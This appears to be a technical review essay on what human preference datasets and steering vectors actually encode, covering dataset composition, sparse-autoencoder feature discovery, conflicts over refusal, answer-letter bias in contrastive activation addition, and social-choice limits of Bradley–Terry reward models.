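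| Dataset | Who or what judged | Question | Source of responses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | Which reply is more helpful and honest? Separately, which is more harmful? | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | About 162,000 comparisons |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries | How good is each answer, from "Terrible" to "Perfect"? | 21 models | 68,371 rated answers |
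| LMArena | Website visitors | Which answer is better, or is it a tie, or are both bad? | Over 50 models by January 2024 | Over 3 million votes |
| Stanford Human Preferences 2 | Reddit users | None (upvotes) | Other Reddit users | About 4.8 million comparisons |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators | Which of four responses do you prefer? | A Llama model, mostly prompted for diverse values | 233,319 comparisons |
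| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | How well does each answer do on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness? | 17 models, four answers per prompt | About 64,000 prompts |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | What grade from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity? | Mostly Nvidia models | About 10,000 pairs |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI together | Which answer is more helpful? Which is safer? | Llama-family models | About 167,000 comparisons |
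| Skywork-Reward | Varies by source dataset | Varies | Existing public datasets | 80,000 pairs |

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference dataset into three steps, each with its own probability:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | responses, prompt)

A preference about a feature is measurable if the two responses differ in that feature often enough for labels to reveal the preference. The prompts and responses determine which preferences are measurable before anyone labels them. A preference is expressed if the labels favour or disfavour the feature.

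If a feature never differs within a pair, its entry in the pair difference z is always zero. The directions learned by difference in means and by regression with any penalty then also have a zero in that entry, however strongly the annotators feel about the feature.

Most features fall somewhere between never and always. Score a feature +1 when only the chosen response has it, −1 when only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Its entry in the difference in means is then

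(share of pairs that differ) × (2 × win rate − 1)

where the win rate is how often the response with the feature wins. Suppose 5% of pairs set a religious answer against a secular one, and annotators choose the religious answer 80% of the time. The entry is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If every pair differs in length and the longer response wins 55% of the time, the entry for length is 0.10. The difference in means therefore gives more than three times as much weight to a faint taste for length as to a strong taste for religious answers. Regression would restore the order, with weights of 1.39 for religion and 0.20 for length, although the first would be noisy because so few pairs bear on it.

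Zhang and colleagues found that this happens with ordinary chatbot responses. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that their values ranged widely from traditional to secular, and from security to self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Averaged across models, four independent answers from the same model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. A single request for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%, even though it didn't mention tradition or religion.

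They then tried to train each value into Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from PRISM, and a GPT-4o judge chose the response that better fitted the value. Models trained on independently sampled responses, including PRISM's own from 21 models, beat the originals only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. Models trained on responses written to be diverse won roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

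The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the higher scores measure how well a model learned that judge's preferences and may overstate what people would notice. The difference between the datasets is still informative because only the responses changed. When a judge has to choose the more traditional of two secular answers, its label is probably mostly noise.

### Finding features nobody specified

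Checking a dataset for length or politeness is easy, but it finds only what someone thought to check. Movva and colleagues instead learned the list of features from the data. They used an OpenAI model to turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. The autoencoder describes each pair with an average of four active features out of 32, and the sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.

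Like PCA, the autoencoder is trained without the labels, so its features describe only measurable preferences. But they are much easier to name than principal components. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 autoencoder features received a description that passed a reliability test, compared with 4.9 of the top 32 principal components.

To write the descriptions, GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and put the difference into words. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which response fitted the description better. Movva and colleagues kept a feature if these marks correlated significantly with its values. For each feature they kept, they fitted

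P(A preferred) = sigmoid(a + βf + γℓ)

where f is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and a, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps features from getting credit merely because they come with longer responses.

Each result is a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus the chance when it has less. A change of −31 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time, 15.5 points below an even chance, and the one with less wins about 65.5%.

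A regression on all the features together had an average AUC of 0.672 over five datasets, where AUC measures ranking accuracy and guessing scores 0.5. A reward model built on a three-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.766. The regression's share of the reward model's improvement over guessing, averaged across the datasets, was 67%. It was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. Some of what they miss depends on how a response fits its prompt, which the features don't measure. Adding terms for that relationship raised the AUC of a classifier on the full embeddings of HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

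The features also partly match the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and in 60% of cases an AI judge matched the explanation to at least one of the pair's active features. With four randomly chosen inactive features instead, the judge found a match 33% of the time. Across five datasets, 43 of the autoencoder method's top 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that asks a language model to propose principles from individual pairs.

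The feature descriptions deserve more caution than the predictions. The average correlation between a feature and its description is only 0.33. I estimate roughly that a correlation of about 0.18 would pass the significance test on 300 pairs, so some descriptions capture only a small part of what activates a feature. The length of the feature list also depends on the chosen size of the autoencoder. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features gave 24 distinct ones, and one with 128 gave 72. A rerun on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model produced similar features, which suggests that the list doesn't depend heavily on OpenAI's embedding, at least for that dataset.

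Any embedding may still miss some properties of an answer. Movva and colleagues think embeddings are unlikely to register whether an answer is correct, so they removed questions with objective answers, such as mathematics and coding, along with all non-English text. A language model's own activations may well separate correct from incorrect answers. A direction computed from those activations could then reflect preferences that the embedding-based method can't detect.

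### What the labels favour

Across the datasets, people prefer direct, relevant answers, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences appear in only one or a few datasets.

Comparing PRISM and Community Alignment shows how much the responses affect what a preference dataset can teach. Both projects asked people to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, the responses differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a subject like abortion at all. In Community Alignment, they differ in content, such as luxury versus budget options or practical steps versus changes of mindset. Movva and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models and Community Alignment asked one model for varied responses. PRISM's 50-word limit may also contribute, because it leaves little room for answers to differ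 in substance.

The table lists selected features from all seven datasets. The last column gives the result of the difference-in-means formula, with every difference treated as one unit and without the adjustment for length. These figures are rough, but they show which features would dominate a simple average. Tulu is the mixture of preference data used to train the open model Tulu 3.

| Dataset | Feature | Share of pairs that differ | Change in win rate (points) | Rough entry in difference in means |
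|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 | +0.09 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 | −0.05 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 | −0.03 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 | −0.01 |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences | 23% | +44 | +0.10 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 | −0.03 |
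| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | 16% | −48 | −0.08 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 | −0.04 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | 10% | +7 | +0.01 |
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of advice | 11% | +3 | under +0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | 27% | −34 | −0.09 |
| Tulu | Short, minimal response | 42% | −34 | −0.14 |

On Arena, refusal has the largest effect on any single vote, but formatting differs in nearly three times as many pairs and would contribute more to the difference in means. Adding the difference-in-means vector to a model to make it more helpful may mostly make it use more bullet points.

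Community Alignment's result on sustainability shows a risk of deliberately varying responses. The examples suggest that annotators rejected the remarks about sustainability because they were out of place. One user wanted outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another asked how to build a website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Asking a model for diverse values made sustainability measurable, but mostly in conversations where nobody had asked about it. A direction learned from these pairs would push against mentioning sustainability in general, even in answers to people who want to know about it.

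### The same feature with opposite signs

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so similar features from two datasets aren't strictly comparable. Movva and colleagues therefore chose a set of general features and had GPT-5 mini mark them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lower it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favour an informal tone, while in PRISM the largest effect is an aversion to that tone. Reddit users like responses that take a critical stance and dwell on harms, but Community Alignment's annotators dislike such responses.

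The preference for jokes on Reddit is weaker than the paper's abstract might suggest. In the features learned from Reddit alone, a response gains three points for giving a joke in place of advice but loses three if it is a curt, dismissive quip.

The datasets' most consequential conflict is over refusal. Arena voters penalise it, whereas annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalise compliance with harmful requests. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions they were asked. An Arena visitor wrote the prompt and presumably wants it answered, while workers in half of the original HH-RLHF project had to pick the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues had already found this conflict within their own data, where models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other.

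Combining the datasets wouldn't resolve their conflict over refusals. If refusing on Arena and declining violent or illegal requests in HH-RLHF were the same feature, its entries would be roughly −0.050 for Arena and +0.013 for HH-RLHF. A mixture would need about four HH-RLHF pairs for every Arena pair to bring the refusal entry to zero, and the resulting direction would represent neither group's view.

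The Arena and HH-RLHF features may not be quite the same, though. Several of the Arena examples that Movva and colleagues print are requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. Some annotators could consistently want a model to write the fiction and decline to help with the crime. Part of the apparent conflict may come from differences between the prompts, which a single direction can't capture.

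### Changing the labels

To test whether the refusal feature affects training, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena votes and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of several responses. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had evidently learned to prefer unsafe responses. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, typically pairs in which voters had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. After retraining, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. The abstract reports this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points.

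The retrained model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and its accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The two Arena releases in the study held about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small share of the labels had a large effect. The pairs with those labels also had the most extreme values of the feature, so each influences a direction more than an ordinary pair does.

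Swapping labels replaces the Arena voters' judgement with the developers', on a subject where the developers have decided that the votes shouldn't count. It doesn't reveal a hidden preference for safety among the voters. The same 1,000 swaps also changed Arena's ranking of models. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro.

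Removing refusals wouldn't have solved the whole problem. When Movva and colleagues left out every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data), voters still preferred sexual content by the same margin.

### Weights for individual annotators

An average can also hide disagreement among the annotators of a single dataset. Community Alignment identifies its annotators by number, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. This let Movva and colleagues estimate how much the weight on each feature varies from person to person. They assumed that individual weights follow a bell curve and estimated its mean and spread.

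Annotators differ most in whether they prefer prose or lists. The mean weight on prose is −0.37, so annotators prefer lists on average, but the standard deviation is 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. By this estimate, about 18% of annotators prefer prose, and the average direction points the wrong way for them. Preferences also vary with background. For example, the weight on cultural or spiritual reflections is correlated with political leaning, and the preference for lists varies with age, gender and education.

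Movva and colleagues personalised only the weight on prose. They fitted general weights on data from people with few annotations, then adjusted the prose weight for each remaining annotator using one to 16 of that person's conversations. A penalty kept the adjustment near zero unless the person's choices supported a larger one. This lets a developer adapt formatting to each person without also adapting political content, whereas the mixtures of reward heads in Luo and colleagues' method can shift many unnamed preferences at once.

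The benefit was small: with 16 conversations, AUC on an annotator's other choices rose by up to 1.1 points. When only a few conversations were available, picking those whose responses differed most in their use of prose or lists helped, since you can't tell from a person's choice between two bulleted answers whether they like bullets.

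## How does the way the pairs are built change the direction?

Researchers can search natural data, in which people have compared responses that models wrote for other purposes, for pairs that differ in a trait. They can also have responses written to order, with and without the trait, or use multiple-choice questions in two versions that differ only in the answer letter. Each method leaves its own unwanted features in the pair difference z.

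### What else differs within a pair

Natural pairs contain differences that users see in practice, but every z from them also includes differences in length, format and the habits of the models that wrote the two responses. Like length in the correctness-and-length example, these can change the direction of the difference in means.

Writing prompts to elicit a chosen trait gives more control over the pairs. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they used five prompts designed to elicit it and five designed to elicit its opposite or something neutral. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, ran the 200 combinations through Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracted one group's average activation at layer 15 from the other's. But whoever writes the prompts also decides what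 the trait means. The vegan persona in this study is a vegan advocate, so its vector probably includes some of a campaigner's tone. Because the 200 examples share ten prompts, adding questions would average out the quirks of the questions but not those of the prompts.

Panickssery and colleagues matched the two sides of each pair even more closely in contrastive activation addition. One of their questions is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The two versions are identical until the answer letter, where the researchers read the activation, so topic, length and tone cancel exactly within each pair. The remaining difference is the model's response to the letter, which is useful only if the model represents "A" as consent to the change and not just as the letter A.

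### How an answer letter gets into the vector

Write b for the part of the difference that comes from the behaviour, and ℓ for the part that comes from reading "A" instead of "B". Then z = b + ℓ for questions where A shows the behaviour, and z = b − ℓ for questions where B does. If A is the target answer in a share p of the questions, the difference in means is

m = b + (2p − 1)ℓ

With p = 0.7, the vector contains 0.4ℓ. If ℓ is three times as long as b, the letter contributes more to the vector than the behaviour does. An exact half-and-half split removes the letter's contribution. Assigning letters by coin toss leaves about ℓ/√n for n questions, which is a tenth of ℓ for 100 questions.

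When Panickssery and colleagues projected real activations onto two principal components, the points always separated by answer letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10 and was absent at layer 9. A vector from an earlier layer would probably contain little of the behaviour, and any imbalance in the letters could dominate it.

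Even an exact split cancels ℓ only if ℓ is the same in both halves of the data. If the model represents the gap between the letters as ℓ₁ when A is the target and as ℓ₂ when B is, the average keeps ½(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). Datasets with the answers "Yes" and "No" have the same problem, since a vector for agreeing with statements can be mistaken for a vector for the opinions in them.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

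In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition one input at a time on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). They used 40 datasets, most of them with 1,000 questions that a language model had written about a personality trait, an opinion or a risky goal. For each dataset, they built the vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on half. They randomised which letter stood for the target answer and, where the answers were "Yes" and "No", which of those words did.

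On each test question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the model's raw score for the target letter minus its raw score for the other letter. The slope of a line fitted to the seven values shows how strongly the vector shifts the model's answer to that question. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the target answer less likely.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and each had some negative ones. In several datasets, almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. Earlier studies had reported averages, which can rise even when results get worse on many inputs.

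The letter or word used for the target answer explained much of this variation in some datasets, although the training data were balanced. Questions were easier to steer toward B with the vector for accepting a neutral change of goals, and toward A with a vector for self-awareness as a language model. "Yes" tended to be an easier target than "No". Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. A developer can correct a model's general tendency to pick A by subtracting a constant from A's score, but this doesn't correct steerability bias, because steerability is measured as a slope and a constant doesn't change it.

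Such a bias could reverse the vector's effect on half the inputs. Suppose that adding the vector shifts the scores by 0.5 towards the target answer and by 0.8 towards A, whatever the question. Questions with target A gain 1.3, and questions with target B lose 0.3. The average gain is 0.5, even though half the inputs moved the wrong way. This would produce two clusters of slopes, and Tan and colleagues often found two clusters in the datasets that were hardest to steer. In many datasets, however, letters and words left most of the variation unexplained.

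The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But most behaviours had only one dataset, so the result can't separate the effect of question design from the effect of the behaviour.

### Does agreement among the pairs predict success?

Since then, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, have investigated why datasets differ. They used 36 datasets from the same collection and the same Llama model, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They also measured the cosine similarity between each pair difference and the resulting vector. In datasets where the pair differences agreed in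 direction, the vector had a larger average effect and moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis submitted in June 2025, uses the same model and datasets, so it extends these results but doesn't independently confirm them. It also shows how weakly the pair differences agree in direction. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair difference is about twice as long as the average of all the differences, and in the least steerable it is more than four times as long. The average is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If all pair differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

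Agreement should also determine how many pairs a stable vector needs. Let a be the average cosine between a pair difference and the vector that unlimited pairs would give. If the pair differences have equal lengths and their deviations from that vector point in many different directions, a vector from n pairs has a cosine with it of about

1 / √(1 + (1/a² − 1)/n)

The table solves this for n.

| Agreement, a | Pairs needed for a cosine of 0.90 | Pairs needed for a cosine of 0.95 |
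|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 139 |
| 0.1 | about 420 | about 920 |

In a thesis covering 36 datasets, Braun computed a reference vector for each dataset from 500 pairs. Braun then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. The more steerable datasets generally reached high values with fewer pairs.

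The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the figures slightly. Vectors from two separate samples would also be less similar to each other than either is to a reference vector from a large sample. By the same approximation, if a is 0.25, two vectors from 100 pairs each would have a cosine of about 0.87.

Neither study measured agreement among ordinary preference pairs, which is probably lower because they differ in so many ways. If it were 0.1, the vector from the 100 pairs that La Cava and Tagarelli used would have a cosine of only about 0.71 with the vector from unlimited pairs.

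Vector length probably explains part of the link between agreement and effect size. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, and averaging pair differences that agree produces a longer vector, which can shift the scores further regardless of what it represents. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way is better evidence than effect size, because lengthening a vector doesn't usually turn a wrong-way shift into a right-way one.

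The differences within pairs can also agree because of something other than the intended behaviour. If every chosen response is longer than the rejected one, the differences will agree partly because of length. Braun's thesis has a similar case, in which one side of every pair begins with an instruction encouraging the behaviour and the other with an instruction discouraging it. When Braun read the activations before the model had seen any answer, ten such pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets, presumably because every difference contained the contrast between the two instructions. Yet the resulting vectors were no more reliable than those from bare questions with an answer letter. So although agreement helps predict which behaviours will respond to steering when the format is fixed, it is a poor guide to choosing the format.

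### More examples and wider separation

Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations for target answers were more separated from those for opposite answers. They measured this separation by projecting both groups onto the line through their means, then dividing the distance between the means by the spread within the groups.

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between separation and the average trait score of the steered answers across their 50 behaviours. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. With only 50 behaviours, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, so the result rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

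The two studies measure separation differently. Bas and Novak describe it once as a difference between average activations and once as a difference between trait scores, and neither divides by the spread. Two groups whose means are 10 units apart hardly overlap if each has a spread of 2, but mostly overlap if each has a spread of 20. Still, the definition can't be the whole explanation, because Braun's thesis reports that the raw pair differences were also longer in the more steerable datasets.

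The measure of success probably matters more. Braun and colleagues measured how far the vector changed the model's answer, whereas Bas and Novak scored how much of the trait the steered answer showed. An already agreeable model can score highly on agreeableness without the vector. Bas and Novak's examples also came from contrasting prompts, and if these prompts work like the contrasting instructions in the thesis, the examples will separate into two groups even for behaviours that are hard to steer.

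More pairs helped across the studies. Bas and Novak computed vectors from sets of different sizes and added them at strengths from 1 to 10. In the results they show, which are for the vegan persona, vectors from small sets did best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose. The raw distance between the two groups' averages shrank as the sets grew.

Averaging should produce this shrinkage, because the average of a few noisy differences is too long when some of the noise hasn't cancelled. With a = 0.25, an average of ten pairs is about 1.6 times as long as it would be with unlimited pairs, and an average of 100 is about 1.07 times as long. The extra length can damage the text without adding to the trait, which may be why vectors from small sets failed at lower strengths. A large raw difference can also come from having few pairs, so it isn't a good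 reason to prefer a dataset without checking how many pairs were averaged.

More pairs may not make steering work for every behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for a plain instruction to the same model, but only 51.4 for public figures, where the instruction scored 89.1. Bas and Novak attribute the gap to knowledge that a vector can't supply. It may also be that answering as Marie Curie requires different content for each question, so the differences within the pairs may share little beyond her tone. High trait scores can also be misleading, since steered answers averaged only 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted ones.

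### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

The same questions can give very different vectors when they are formatted differently. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which used different combinations of an appended answer letter, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. The cosine between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07, nearly a right angle, to 0.86. Every format raised the score of the target answer on average, and none was clearly best. According to Braun's thesis, the score fell for between 29% and 43% of inputs, depending on the format.

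Datasets that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy to steer with the others, and the correlation was above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. Across individual inputs, the correlation was much less consistent and sometimes negative. Two vectors with the same average success can therefore work on different questions, so two researchers can get similar benchmark scores without having found the same direction.

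The thesis concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data probably can't remove it. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because all seven formats used the same underlying questions. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors from different safety datasets differed in strength even when the number of examples and the method were the same, which suggests that the choice of examples matters too.

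The text around the question also affects the direction. Tan and colleagues inserted instructions for or against a behaviour into the system message, which sets a chat model's general instructions, or into the user's message. The more the unsteered model's answers differed between two versions of the prompt, the less similar the vectors from those versions were (rank correlation −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen).

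Steering vectors often still worked when the prompt changed. If a dataset's vector steered well under the original prompt, it also tended to steer well under a new one (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.69), although the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

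### Which token and which layer?

Some of the disagreement between formats probably comes from reading activations at different tokens. At an appended answer letter, the model is predicting what follows the answer, usually a closing bracket. One token earlier, it is predicting the answer itself. Braun's thesis suggests that these two tasks need different computations and so give different vectors. This mismatch affects contrastive activation addition, which computes its vector from activations at the answer letter, but on a test question the vector has to influence the model before it produces a letter.

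In longer text, a trait may show in only a few tokens. Panickssery and colleagues compared the tokens of one answer with their vector for preferring immediate rewards. In that answer, the model chose a larger cake later over a small one now. Tokens about having the larger cake later pointed against the vector, but the words "just a small one now" pointed along it, even though the model was rejecting that option. A direction read from a single token could therefore depend heavily on which token the researcher picked.

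Averaging over the response avoids this but dilutes brief traits. If a trait shifts the activations of 10 tokens out of 200, the average keeps 5% of the shift, whereas it keeps the full shift from an informal tone that affects every token equally. Averaging therefore favors traits of the whole response, such as its tone or language, over a single decisive step, such as the line where a proof goes wrong. None of these studies compared averaging with reading one token on the same preference pairs, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

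The best layer is more consistent. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues also chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama model, and layer 21 for Qwen. They repeated the search on the datasets where steering worked worst, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain those failures.

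Vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, and the similarity falls as the layers get further apart. Panickssery and colleagues found that a vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and that it worked better at some earlier layers than at layer 13. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then. These comparisons partly reflect scale, because activations generally grow with depth and the search used the same multiplier for all layers. Choosing a multiplier for each layer might change which layer works best.

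### Who wrote the responses?

Researchers often compute a direction from text that the steered model didn't write. In preference datasets, the responses usually come from other models, and in contrastive activation addition, the researcher supplies the answer letter. The steered model may not act on such text, as in the buried-gold example from Cao and colleagues. They say these mismatches between the text and the model's behavior are especially common when the answer is unethical.

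Panickssery and colleagues had observed the opposite. When they appended an answer letter and let the model continue, it typically justified the answer, and after a sycophantic letter it agreed with users it would normally contradict. Both observations can be true if the model's continuation supports some answers but not others. In that case, a vector read at the letter would be least reliable for behaviour that the model's training discourages.

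These vectors also affect free writing unevenly. In the seven-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for preferring immediate rewards raised the average score GPT-4 gave for that behaviour from 1.65 to 4.38, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.20. The refusal score stayed at about 4.6 whether the refusal vector was added or subtracted.

In the experiments of Braun and colleagues, formats where the activation was read just before the model answers steered no better than the rest, even though reading it there would seem to solve the problem, since the model hasn't yet seen anyone else's answer. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and all the formats with this earlier reading relied on instructions or worked examples to create the contrast. A cleaner test would have the same people label two sets of natural pairs on the same prompts, one written by the steered model and one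 by other models, and then compare the directions learned from each set.

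## How do annotators and label formats change the direction?

The direction depends on the labels even when the prompts and responses are fixed. In the earlier correctness-and-length example, when the correct answer is longer in half the pairs, the difference in means is (0.5, 0.3), at 31° to the correctness axis.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose annotators click the wrong response in 20% of pairs, whatever the responses contain. Each wrong click turns z into −z, so the average of z falls from m to 0.8m − 0.2m = 0.6m, or (0.30, 0.18). The vector is shorter, but its angle is still 31°. Because z still varies as much at right angles to the vector, a researcher needs about 2.8 times as many pairs (1/0.6²) to estimate the angle with the same precision. The direction from exact regression turns slightly, from 35° to 32°, because wrong clicks lower a 90% win rate to 74% but a 60% win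 rate only to 56%.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of how many more pairs are needed when labels are noisy. If every pair has a right answer and two annotators make random mistakes equally often, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(2 × agreement − 1). For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which gives a factor of almost four. That is probably too high, since some of their disagreement must have been about taste.

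Now suppose that annotators in a hurry decide a quarter of the pairs on length alone. Those pairs average (0, 1), so the whole dataset averages

0.75 × (0.5, 0.3) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0.375, 0.475)

This direction is 52° from correctness and closer to length. Exact regression does hardly better, at 50°. Adding pairs makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the angle. Fewer than 9% of the labels changed, because the longer answer would often have won anyway. These errors all favoured length and turned the direction by 21°, whereas random errors in 20% of labels did not change the angle. The share of correct labels is therefore a poor guide to how far a direction has turned.

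Collecting a second label doesn't fix this. Suppose two annotators from the same pool label each pair, and the researcher keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If an annotator prefers one response with probability p, the pair contributes to the average in proportion to 2p − 1 with one label, and to p² − (1 − p)², which also equals 2p − 1, with two matching labels. The difference in means gets longer because the researcher has dropped pairs that cancelled out, but its direction doesn't change.

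### What happens when people with different tastes are pooled?

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making an error. Suppose two groups of equal size care equally about correctness, but one prefers long answers and the other prefers short ones. Their means are (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3), so the pooled mean is (0.5, 0). Pooling hides the fact that everyone has a length preference, as averaging did when the preferred length depended on the prompt. Regression on the pooled data gives (1.10, 0), which also understates how much people care about correctness, since the correctness weight within each group is 1.30.

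If long answers beat short ones half the time, anonymous comparisons can't show whether the annotators form two camps or are all indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator takes rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices. With a short, a medium and a long answer, two camps would produce two opposite rankings, while indifferent people would produce all six orders equally often. Linking each person's choices across many pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with Community Alignment, can also help.

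*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which question they had to answer. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on labels with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other responses.

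At the best fit, the predicted win rate of each response, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by actual average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this identity back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that a single set of scores had generated the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what follows when the choices don't come from a single set of scores.

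*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. If we count each person's choice between every pair of colours, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red ranks first even though most people prefer blue. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset, even if the annotators and their preferences stay the same.

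The same case shows why annotators might misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue claim to prefer green to red, the counts become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and their favourite wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of strategic labelling among the likely effects of Borda-like training, along with dissatisfied majorities and the loss of rare but important preferences. These predictions come from voting theory and don't measure how large the effects are in trained models.

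Borda count can also rank responses differently from average utility, the benefit of a response averaged over everyone it affects. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Suppose 20% of users are poor and gain 10 units from reading about the grant, while the other 80% gain 1 unit from reading something else. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 2, compared with 0.8 for the alternative, but the alternative wins 80% of comparisons. A compromise can lose similarly. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), the option with the highest total utility isn't the best answer to any single query, and Borda count ranks it second.

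Inconsistent annotators can make the gap smaller. If people choose at random more often when they care less, win rates carry some information about the strength of their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds how much better the best response can be, on average utility, than the Borda winner. The bound is

((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

where β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 1 the best response is at most 1.17 times as good as the Borda winner, and at β = 10 it could be 25 times as good. Labels from perfectly consistent people say nothing about how much each person cares.

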